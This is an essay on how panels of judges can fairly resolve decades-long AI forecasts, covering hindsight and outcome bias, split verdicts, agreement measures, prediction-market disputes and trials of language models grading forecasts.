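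Reciprocal scoring rewards a group when its median answer is close to that of a separate group. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions. Those paid under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. But the researchers had told them to predict the answers of superforecasters, who are a much better guide to the truth than another group of people recruited online. A later panel of leading experts would have no obviously better group to predict.

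Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, partly because most people can't understand how their answers affect their pay. The review also assumes that respondents don't care how anyone uses their answers. That seems unlikely for judges of AI, who may work for the companies concerned or campaign for regulation. A flat fee, published reasons for each vote and disclosed interests would be easier to understand and probably no less effective. LEAP already gives prizes for the best written explanations of forecasts, and organisers could do the same for verdicts.

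### When the panel never meets

The most valuable verdict due from an AI panel concerned a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to define that moment. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which is vague for a contract. A later agreement reportedly required systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

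In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave the two companies opposing interests in the verdict, with OpenAI gaining if the panel verified AGI. Because the process began with a declaration by OpenAI, AGI could in principle have arrived without the panel ever considering it.

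The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement, under which its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies eliminated it. The panel apparently never ruled on anything.

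The Turing test bet has lasted much longer, but it depends on the Long Now Foundation to fill empty seats. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says the registry that hosts the bet is poorly maintained and that its website was effectively unusable for several years, and recommends winding the registry down. The registry's most famous bet, Warren Buffett's wager that the S&P 500 would outperform hedge funds, needed no judges, and the other side conceded early. An organiser with a panel due in 2045 should probably name a second institution that can take over, and set aside the judges' fees in advance.

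Forecasters also need to know how they will be scored if the panel never meets. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the panel will meet, and a 36% chance of a "yes" verdict if it does. If the organisers count a missing verdict as "no", the best forecast is 0.7 × 36% ≈ 25%, which partly measures confidence in the organisers. The organisers should instead void the question if the panel never meets.

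Voiding can still distort the results if the panel's survival depends on what happens. Suppose rapid progress has a 50% chance, and the panel has a 60% chance of surviving if progress is rapid and 90% if it isn't. Among the cases where a panel meets, progress is rapid in 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45) = 40%. The forecaster should therefore say 40% rather than 50%, even if the judges are never wrong.

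## Hindsight bias in the judges

Judges who meet in 2045 will know how things turned out, which is the reason for waiting. But people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias matters more when judges interpret an old forecast or decide how much credit it deserves than when they decide whether something happened.

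*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three forms of the bias. Suppose that in 2026 a judge gave rapid AI progress a 30% chance, and it then happened.

- Memory distortion: the judge recalls having said 50%.
- Inevitability: the judge thinks that rapid progress was bound to happen, given how much companies were investing.
- Foreseeability: the judge feels that they saw it coming.

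These forms of hindsight bias don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. Showing judges their old answers would correct their memories, but it might not change how foreseeable or inevitable they think the outcome was.

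### Fischhoff's experiments

In the classic 1975 experiments, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

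Telling people that an outcome had occurred raised the average probability they assigned to it in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who didn't know how a war had ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

Fischhoff allows that some of this increase could be reasonable, because a result can teach people something about wars of that kind. His next two experiments are harder to explain that way. Knowing the outcome still raised students' estimates by 9.2 points when he told them to answer as if they didn't know it, and by 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of others who hadn't known it. A judge who rates how hard a forecast was at the time has a very similar task.

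Fischhoff also describes a memory test. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

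### The size of the bias, and whether experts escape it

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average effect of d = 0.60 among 890 participants (d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The report of the other failure has a similar title and nearly identical wording for its result, so the two may well describe the same data.

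Two meta-analyses of the wider literature suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39. These results agree fairly well, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

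Guilbault and colleagues also found a smaller effect for real events than for factual quiz questions, which is mildly reassuring for a panel. But Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows when people have a good causal explanation for what happened. People have plenty of time to settle on such an explanation over twenty years, and experts are probably better than most at constructing one.

The direct evidence on experts conflicts. According to Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, the 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, a fairly strong relationship (r = 0.42). In one of the studies it classed as familiar, physicians estimated the chances of different diagnoses. But *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (2016) found the opposite. Participants read an essay about baseball, then tried to answer questions as if they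 hadn't read it. Those who knew more about baseball did worse. The physicians' task is closer to a panel's work than the baseball test is, but organisers still shouldn't assume that expertise will protect their judges from hindsight bias.

### Where the bias enters a panel's work

Hindsight bias should affect plain yes-or-no verdicts least. A judge deciding whether self-driving cars provided 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 doesn't need to recall how likely that once seemed. The bias could still affect verdicts that depend on earlier expectations. A judge who now thinks that household robots were always going to arrive by 2030 may be less willing to call the progress "rapid". This is a guess, since none of these experiments asked people for a verdict on what had happened.

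Hindsight bias may affect judges more when a forecast is vague. Fischhoff's students also rated the importance of each fact in a passage on a seven-point scale, and knowing the outcome changed which facts seemed important. In one group, students who didn't know how the Gurkha war ended gave an average rating of 4.28 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The average was 5.78 among those who read that the British had won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. A judge might likewise give too much weight to the part of a long forecast that came true. But the students were judging the causes of a war, not what a forecaster meant, so this link is an inference too.

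Ratings of difficulty, like the ones Arb gave to science-fiction writers' predictions, are the most exposed to hindsight bias. They depend on how likely an event seemed at the time, which is close to what Fischhoff asked his students to reconstruct. His experiments therefore test the bias in such ratings fairly directly, though they used students reading short passages rather than experts looking back over decades.

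The effect on a forecaster's record could be large. Suppose an event had a 20% chance on the evidence available in 2026, an AI system gave it 60%, and it happened. The system's Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.64 for someone who said 20%, so it leads by 0.48. But if nobody recorded the 20%, judges in 2045 have to reconstruct it. If they overshoot by nine points, as Fischhoff's students did on average, they will say 29%, which makes the comparison score 0.50 and reduces the system's lead to 0.34. Recording a naive forecast in 2026 would avoid the problem.

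### One forecast, read before and after

Suppose that in 2026 an AI system gives an 80% chance that AI tutors will be "a normal part of schooling" in the US by 2040. By then, most pupils use an AI tutor for homework, but few teachers use one in lessons.

One judge reads the forecast in 2026, before she can know any of this, and has to decide what would count as it coming true. She thinks of classrooms and writes that most schools must use AI tutors in lessons. By this criterion the forecast fails, and the system's Brier score is 0.64.

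A second judge reads the forecast in 2040. His children do their homework with an AI tutor every evening, so he thinks first of homework when he reads "schooling". He counts the forecast as correct, and the score is 0.04.

Both readings are reasonable, and hindsight won't always favour the forecaster. If the second judge had spent years following a dispute about AI in classrooms, he might have read "schooling" as the first judge did. But his reading depends on events the system couldn't have known about when it chose the word. Even a modest bias could matter, since one changed reading can reverse a 5–4 vote.

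Someone has to do the first judge's reading in 2026. In 2040, nearly every adult will know roughly how children use AI, so it would be hard to find anyone who could take that judge's place.

### Judging the reasoning by the result

Organisers may also want judges to rate how well a forecaster reasoned. This can introduce outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well. Unlike hindsight bias, it can occur even when the judge knows exactly what the odds were.

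Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with heart disease could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the difference averaged 0.70 points.

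Many of the students remembered their answer to the matching case and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, much larger than the average for hindsight bias. The effect was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

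A panel, like Aiyer's participants, sees only one version of history. Suppose an AI system examines the evidence carefully and gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens. The event isn't strong evidence of bad reasoning, since one in ten such events should happen, but judges will probably mark the reasoning down. Hindsight bias would increase the penalty by making the event seem to have been much more likely than 10%.

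Baron and Hershey point out that the outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a forecaster left only a probability, judges have little besides the outcome to judge it by. This is a good reason to store an AI system's full reasoning and the material it consulted along with its probability.

### How experts explain away their misses

In his study of expert political judgment, Tetlock also looked at how experts responded when their forecasts failed. Many kept their confidence in the theory behind the forecast. Some argued that the predicted event had almost happened. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that they were wrong only about the timing, that an outside shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake, because it was safer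 to overestimate a threat than underestimate it. Tetlock called these arguments belief-system defences.

Such a defence is sometimes true. The bias comes from using it selectively, because experts whose forecasts come true have little reason to ask whether they nearly failed. If forecasters or their allies sit on the panel, they may vote for "partially realised" because "it almost happened", or allow an extra two years because "only the timing was wrong". Opponents of the forecaster may dismiss a correct forecast as luck.

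Organisers can still allow for near misses and predictions that come true late if they set the allowance in advance and apply it to every forecaster. Armstrong's extra two years for Kurzweil's predictions would be fair under those conditions.

### Criteria and views recorded at the start

Telling judges to ignore what they know probably won't help much. Fischhoff's instruction to do so reduced the average effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

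Organisers could instead fix the criteria before anyone knows the outcome. The nearest test concerns scientists who preregister their predictions, or record them before seeing the data. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, found that preregistering was unrelated to hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that the study covered 351 people who presented posters at conferences, and that the correlation between preregistering and later regarding the results as expected was −0.01.

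This is weaker evidence against written criteria than it may seem. The study measured how expected the results felt, and criteria can guide a verdict without changing that feeling. If the 2026 notes require AI tutors to be in use during lessons, use for homework doesn't count, even if counting it seems natural in 2040.

Organisers could also record the judges' own views in 2026, which would show how far their memories had shifted and may reduce the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, some participants ended the main session by judging events as if they didn't know the outcome, and others ended it by judging with hindsight. Two weeks later, when all of them tried to judge without hindsight, the first group gave the true outcomes an average of 54% and the second gave them 63%. Nobody knows whether such a difference would last for twenty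 years. Recording views also works only for judges recruited at the start, who then have forecasts of their own to defend.

### Separating the description from the forecasts

Another remedy is to divide the work between two panels, so that the people who describe what happened don't know what anyone predicted:

1. In 2026, readers turn each forecast into specific conditions, and the organisers lock them away.
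2. In 2045, the first panel writes a description of what has happened in each field, without seeing the forecasts or the conditions.
3. The second panel compares the conditions with the description and marks each one as met, not met or not covered.
4. The organisers send the first panel questions about the gaps, mixed with questions that have nothing to do with any forecast.

In the tutoring example, the first panel might write that most pupils use AI tutors at home and that about 15% of schools use them in lessons. The second panel would then only have to check whether 15% meets the condition "most schools". The first panel can't slant its description to help a forecaster, because it doesn't know what the forecaster predicted.

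None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The first step matters most, because without it the second panel has to interpret the original wording in 2045, with hindsight. Withholding the description until that panel has read the forecasts wouldn't solve this, because its members have lived through the same twenty years. Even related knowledge can be enough to cause the bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier finding that people's memories of their estimates shifted after they learned the true values of other objects in the same domain, not just the ones they had estimated.

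Two panels also cost more than one, and a general description will miss many details. If the first panel leaves out half of what the conditions require, resolution will depend mostly on the answers to follow-up questions. Those questions reveal which topics the forecasters cared about, though not what they predicted.

### Hiding the forecaster and imagining other outcomes

Hiding who made each forecast should limit favouritism, because a judge can't easily defend an ally whose forecast they can't identify. It doesn't reduce hindsight bias, because the judge still knows what happened. The judges may also recognise a famous forecast or an AI system's style. Organisers could have someone rewrite all the forecasts in a common format, but a careless rewrite can change their meaning, as when Kott and Perconti turned "it is possible" into "will". It would be safer to ask every forecaster, human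 or machine, to use the same format from the start.

Judges could also try to imagine how things might have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce hindsight bias. But Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, report smaller effects. These findings are compatible if most of the attempts used methods that don't work, such as warnings. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues estimate that training students against cognitive biases in general has a small benefit, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Asking each judge to write down one plausible alternative history would take little effort and is probably worth doing, but it shouldn't be the main safeguard.

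The organisers would do better to collect ratings of difficulty and reasoning in 2026, when the raters can't be biased by outcomes they don't know. The 2045 panel could then rate a sample of the same forecasts again. If it rated the reasoning higher than the 2026 raters did for forecasts that came true, and lower for those that failed, the organisers could use the differences to estimate how much the outcomes had influenced the judges.

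## Split panels and ambiguous verdicts

Even judges who work from fixed criteria and never see the forecasts will sometimes disagree. The organisers can't tell from a 5–4 vote whether some judges lacked a fact, some read a word differently, or the question had no right answer. They need to find out, because new data can settle a disagreement about facts but not one about what a word means.

### Four reasons for a split

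Suppose a forecast from 2026 says that by 2045 "US hospitals will routinely use AI to diagnose patients". Judges could split over it for four reasons:

- **Facts.** One judge believes that 60% of hospitals do this, and another believes that 35% do.
- **Reading.** One judge counts AI that checks a doctor's diagnosis, and another counts only AI that diagnoses without a doctor.
- **Threshold.** Two judges agree on the meaning and on the figure of 60%, but one thinks that half of hospitals is enough for "routinely" and the other wants 80%.
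- **No determinate answer.** The judges agree on everything above, and the wording still leaves the case open.

Borderline cases of this last kind also make individual judges inconsistent. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

Researchers who study labelled data for AI draw similar distinctions. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They name five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotators. They warn that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different remedies. On a panel, identity would probably affect verdicts through the other four sources.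 For example, a radiologist may know different facts from an economist and apply a stricter standard.

### A short questionnaire

Organisers could separate the causes by asking each judge four questions before the panel discusses its votes:

1. What did you count as "diagnosing"?
2. What percentage of hospitals do you think use AI in this way?
3. What is the lowest percentage at which you would vote "yes"?
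4. Would the opposite vote be a mistake, or would it also be reasonable?

Five judges might answer like this:

| Judge | What counts | Estimate | Lowest for "yes" | Vote | Opposite vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Checking or deciding | 60% | 50% | Yes | Mistake |
| B | Checking or deciding | 35% | 50% | No | Mistake |
| C | Checking or deciding | 60% | 80% | No | Mistake |
| D | Deciding without a doctor | 10% | 50% | No | Mistake |
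| E | Checking or deciding | 50% | "About half" | No | Also reasonable |

The organisers can find out why B, C and D disagree with A by swapping in A's answers one at a time. B would vote "yes" with A's estimate, and C would vote "yes" with A's threshold. D would need A's reading and a new estimate based on it. The organisers can show B better data and ask for a second vote. For C and D, they have to go back to the notes from 2026, and if the notes don't specify the threshold or the reading, more research on hospitals won't help. No evidence would settle E's vote either.

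Judges may adjust a threshold to justify a vote they have already cast, so it would be safer to ask the third question before the vote.

There is some evidence that people can separate errors from valid differences in interpretation when they review their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic online comments, annotators reviewed the cases where they had differed. They had originally chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the variable. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every variable. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid. The annotators may have been generous to their colleagues, and a panel with money or reputations at stake might be less generous.

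A neutral adjudicator could do the sorting instead. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an adjudicator sorted cases where two experts gave different answers about a patient's records. One category was for ambiguous questions or evidence, and another was for answers that were both correct but differed in level of detail.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of questions on which two judges agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

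κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 old forecasts, and each calls 70 of them "false". If they had voted independently at those rates, both would have said "false" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "true" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

The judges have achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

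The same 80% agreement can be worse than chance. If each judge says "false" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. Out of 100 forecasts, the judges then agree that 80 are false and never agree that one came true.

Basic kappa compares two judges who rate the same items. Krippendorff's alpha is needed when there are more judges, some of them skip questions, or the answers form a scale. All three conditions held for the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. For the two judges who agree 80% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.422 = 0.53, almost the same as kappa. On a five-point scale, researchers can weight each disagreement by its squared distance, so "true" against "false" counts 16 times as much as "true" against "weakly true".

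Neither number identifies the cause of a disagreement, and a high value doesn't make the verdicts correct. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they all misread an instruction the same way.

### Five rules for a split panel

Suppose a forecaster gave "yes" 80%, and nine judges vote 5–4 for "yes". The score depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Outcome | Brier score |
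| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | Yes | 0.04 |
| Seven votes needed for "yes", otherwise "no" | No | 0.64 |
| Seven votes needed for either answer, otherwise void | None | None |
| Fractional outcome of one half | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Report every defensible verdict | Yes and no | 0.04 and 0.64 |

A simple majority always produces an answer if the number of judges is odd. It suits disagreements about facts, where extra judges can cancel out each other's errors. When judges disagree about the question's wording, the majority verdict mainly reflects which reading more of them chose.

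Requiring a supermajority reduces wrong verdicts but leaves more questions unresolved. With nine independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, requiring seven votes for either answer cuts the error rate from about 2% under a simple majority to 0.03%, but the panel then reaches no verdict on 26% of questions. Real judges share errors, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller. Counting a failed supermajority as "no" seems worse than voiding the question, because the panel in this example would then miss 26% of the events that happened.

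A fractional outcome of one half blurs what the forecaster meant. Someone who expects a clear "yes" with a 30% chance, a clear "no" with a 30% chance and a half otherwise should answer 50%. So should someone who is certain that the case will be borderline, and someone who expects a coin toss between clear answers. (Scoring against the vote share is another fractional rule, with similar problems.)

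Kalshi, a US prediction market, ran a market on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. It settled the market at a fraction in 2026, after he died, paying traders according to the last price before his death was confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026). That price was 39.5%, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*. Kalshi's rules had specified this to stop people profiting from a death rather than to deal with ambiguity. It would be a poor rule for scoring forecasts, since anyone who copied the market price would get a perfect Brier score.

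### How voiding can change a ranking

Voiding questions that split the panel is neutral on average only if those questions resemble the rest, even though it treats every forecaster alike. They probably won't, because panels are most likely to split on developments that only partly happened, such as a technology that works but that few people use.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a bold system gives "yes" a 90% probability on every question and a cautious system gives it 70%. The panel reaches a clear verdict on 70 questions, 63 of them "yes". It splits on the other 30, and a simple majority vote would resolve 12 of those as "yes".

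| Questions | Bold system (90%) | Cautious system (70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 clear questions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 30 split questions, by majority | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| All 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The bold system wins easily if the organisers void the split questions, but loses if they use the majority verdicts. It was overconfident about developments that only partly happened, and voiding removes exactly those questions.

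Reporting the result under every defensible verdict would expose this. Each split question that counts as "yes" favours the bold system by 0.08, and each that counts as "no" favours the cautious one by 0.32. The bold system leads by a total of 2.8 on the clear questions, so it wins if more than 17 of the 30 split questions count as "yes". The organisers can publish that threshold and let readers judge whether it is plausible. If one system wins however the split questions are resolved, the organisers can rank the two without resolving them. Reporting results this way seems the best default for disagreements about wording, though it gives developers no single score to train a system on.

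### What forecasting platforms do

Metaculus distinguishes two kinds of unresolvable question and scores neither. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are known but the question is unclear, or when events overturn one of the question's assumptions. Until April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both.

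This roughly separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about words. The platform's main argument for voiding is fairness. If two people read the criteria carefully and reasonably interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

Metaculus also warns about questions that can realistically only resolve "yes" or be annulled. An example might be whether any company secretly built a certain AI system before 2030, if the organisers would annul the question for lack of evidence. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 10% should still answer close to 100%, because the forecast will count only if the question resolves "yes".

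For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. The council is a small version of a later panel, meant to reduce the number of ambiguous resolutions. Metaculus also says that good questions are harder to write the further they extend into the future.

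### The vote on Zelensky's suit

Prediction markets can't void a question so easily when traders have money on it. In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He later appeared at a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account posted that he was "in a suit", and that more than $160 million came to depend on the definition of a suit.

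Polymarket sends disputes to holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token, who vote on the answer. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit first resolved to "yes", but token holders reversed it after a challenge. They had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Some traders accused large token holders of manipulating the result. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports a final vote of 93.25% for "no suit", 5.44% for "yes" and 0.02% for "Unknown / 50-50".

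Everyone could see the same photographs, so the dispute was about what the word meant. The vote was still lopsided. The percentages count tokens rather than people, so a few large holders can produce a lopsided result even when opinion is divided. An organiser who looked only at the vote share would have missed the ambiguity.

The suit is one of several such cases. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's own US platform had gone "live" when it opened to a small group of testers. Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (2026) reports another over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. These questions ran for months at most and concerned ordinary words.

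### Scoring forecasts that were never precise

Some forecasts are vague about both the event and its probability. A team mostly from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that works for the US government, developed a way to score them. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) applied it to 14 documents on international politics, including two declassified US intelligence estimates.

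The researchers extracted 237 events from the documents, keeping the original wording even when it was very vague. Experienced professionals then read each document and wrote down the probability they thought it was meant to convey for each event, setting aside their own beliefs. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor those probabilities, researched whether each event had happened and could answer "I don't know".

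The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 among the three who read everything. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If each rater's share of "true" verdicts was close to the share among the final verdicts, kappa would be about 0.56. Lehner and colleagues estimated from the 79% agreement that each rater was right 88% of the time, since two independent raters with that accuracy would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of events. Correcting for these errors barely changed the results, but the correction assumes that the raters made their mistakes independently.

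The inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, which is similar to the calibration of experts who state their probabilities directly. That average covers only the 187 events that received a verdict. The other 50, or 21%, were left out, including a forecast that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers had inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% for that forecast, and the two raters disagreed about whether the event had happened.

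Lehner and colleagues also checked whether hindsight had influenced the readers, who inferred probabilities after the events for 11 documents and near the start of the forecast period for three. Hindsight should have made the first group look more accurate, but the gap between the average probabilities for events that happened and events that didn't was 0.15 in that group and 0.37 in the second. This is weaker evidence against hindsight bias than it appears, because 14 of the 23 events in the second group that didn't happen came from a single forecast about Sudan, which readers took to mean that those events were very unlikely.

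An AI system can state its own probabilities, so readers don't need to infer them. Blind raters would still be useful, as would the option to answer "don't know". The raters in this study looked back only a few years, so a panel looking back twenty years should expect to leave more than a fifth of such vague forecasts unresolved.

### When the meaning changes

Over decades, judges may come to agree on what a word means and still mean something different by it from the forecaster. This could easily happen with "AGI", which OpenAI's charter, its contract with Microsoft and the LEAP survey have already defined in different ways. People might raise the standard each time a system meets it, or companies might lower it by applying the label to their products.

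Writing down a definition helps, but definitions can drift too. LEAP's main definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Each part depends on the year:

- The best professionals of 2045 may work with AI constantly, which would make them much harder to beat than those of 2026.
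- Occupations that AI has taken over completely may no longer exist. A judge who uses the 2045 list would then check only the jobs in which people still have an advantage, and might conclude that AGI never arrived.
- If a lawyer costs $100 an hour in 2026, a system can cost up to $500. If competition from AI cuts the lawyer's rate to $20, the limit falls to $100, and a system that costs $300 no longer qualifies.

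Organisers can prevent much of this by tying the comparison to 2026, with a saved list of occupations, wages adjusted for inflation, and professionals who work without AI. They could also ask the judges for two verdicts, one under the 2026 definition and one under whatever "AGI" means to them in 2045. Only the first should count towards the score.

In 2026, the organisers could write descriptions of 20 imaginary AI systems and ask readers which ones are AGI. The judges of 2045 could then classify the same 20, to check whether they are applying the old meaning. If the readers accepted 12 and the judges accept only seven, all among those 12, the judges are using a stricter standard, and the organisers can show them the five disputed descriptions before they vote.

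## Language models as judges of old forecasts

Human panels are slow. Jonny Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that Arb took about eight person-weeks to grade the forecasts of three science-fiction writers. An organiser who wants verdicts on thousands of forecasts, or a new set every year, could use a language model instead. In *HN Time Capsule*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) had ChatGPT 5.1 compare 930 ten-year-old discussions from the technology forum Hacker News with what happened later and grade the commenters on how prescient they were. This cost about $60, or six cents per discussion.

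Like Arb's difficulty ratings, grades for prescience are very vulnerable to hindsight bias. With yearly grading, scores may also rise only because a new model grades more leniently than the one it replaced. To check for this, organisers would need to have each new model regrade some of the old forecasts.

### A trial on one Asimov article

Spicer, who works at Sage, tried to automate two parts of Arb's study: finding the predictions in a text and scoring them. OpenAI's o1 model extracted the predictions from an article Isaac Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. The scoring followed Arb's scale of 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 0 for wrong.

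Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article. The model listed 15, but some were parts of the same Arb prediction, so its list covered only 10 of the 14. It gave seven of those 10 the same score as Arb had. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, and Spicer suspects the model left them out because the prompt asked only for predictions about technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the moon, and the model had probably merged them with similar predictions.

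Ten scores are far too few to show how well a model grades. Seven matches out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the long-run rate of agreement. Spicer had also adjusted the prompt a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which makes the seven matches weaker evidence. The number of predictions that o1 found in the article varied from 12 to 17 between runs, which could by itself change a forecaster's percentage. A match with Arb also doesn't make a grade correct, since readers disputed some of Arb's grades.

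### Resolving 1,499 questions automatically

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran a much larger test at the company FutureSearch. Their system uses agents, meaning models that can search the web, for every step:

1. Agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, drafted 14,073 questions, and added precise criteria to each.
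2. Other agents rated the questions. To survive, a question had to be "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and the agents had to be very certain that another agent could resolve it. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left.
3. In January 2026, after the deadlines had passed, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. When they disagreed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

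An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The expert found four errors. The system had given two questions the wrong yes-or-no answer and should have annulled the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 95% of the resolutions are correct and about 96% of the questions are sound. The error rate for resolutions could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%. At 13 minutes each, resolving all 1,499 questions by hand would take one person about 325 hours.

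This is a good result for questions of this kind, but the system kept only 11% of the questions it drafted. A question such as "Has AI progress been rapid?" would probably have failed the check for ambiguity. The questions also covered less than three months, so nearly all the sources were still online. By 2045, many of the web pages that could settle a forecast from 2026 will have disappeared.

Even on recent questions, the agents struggled to use databases that require filling in a search form and to establish that obscure events hadn't happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong because finding no news of such an event is poor evidence that it didn't occur.

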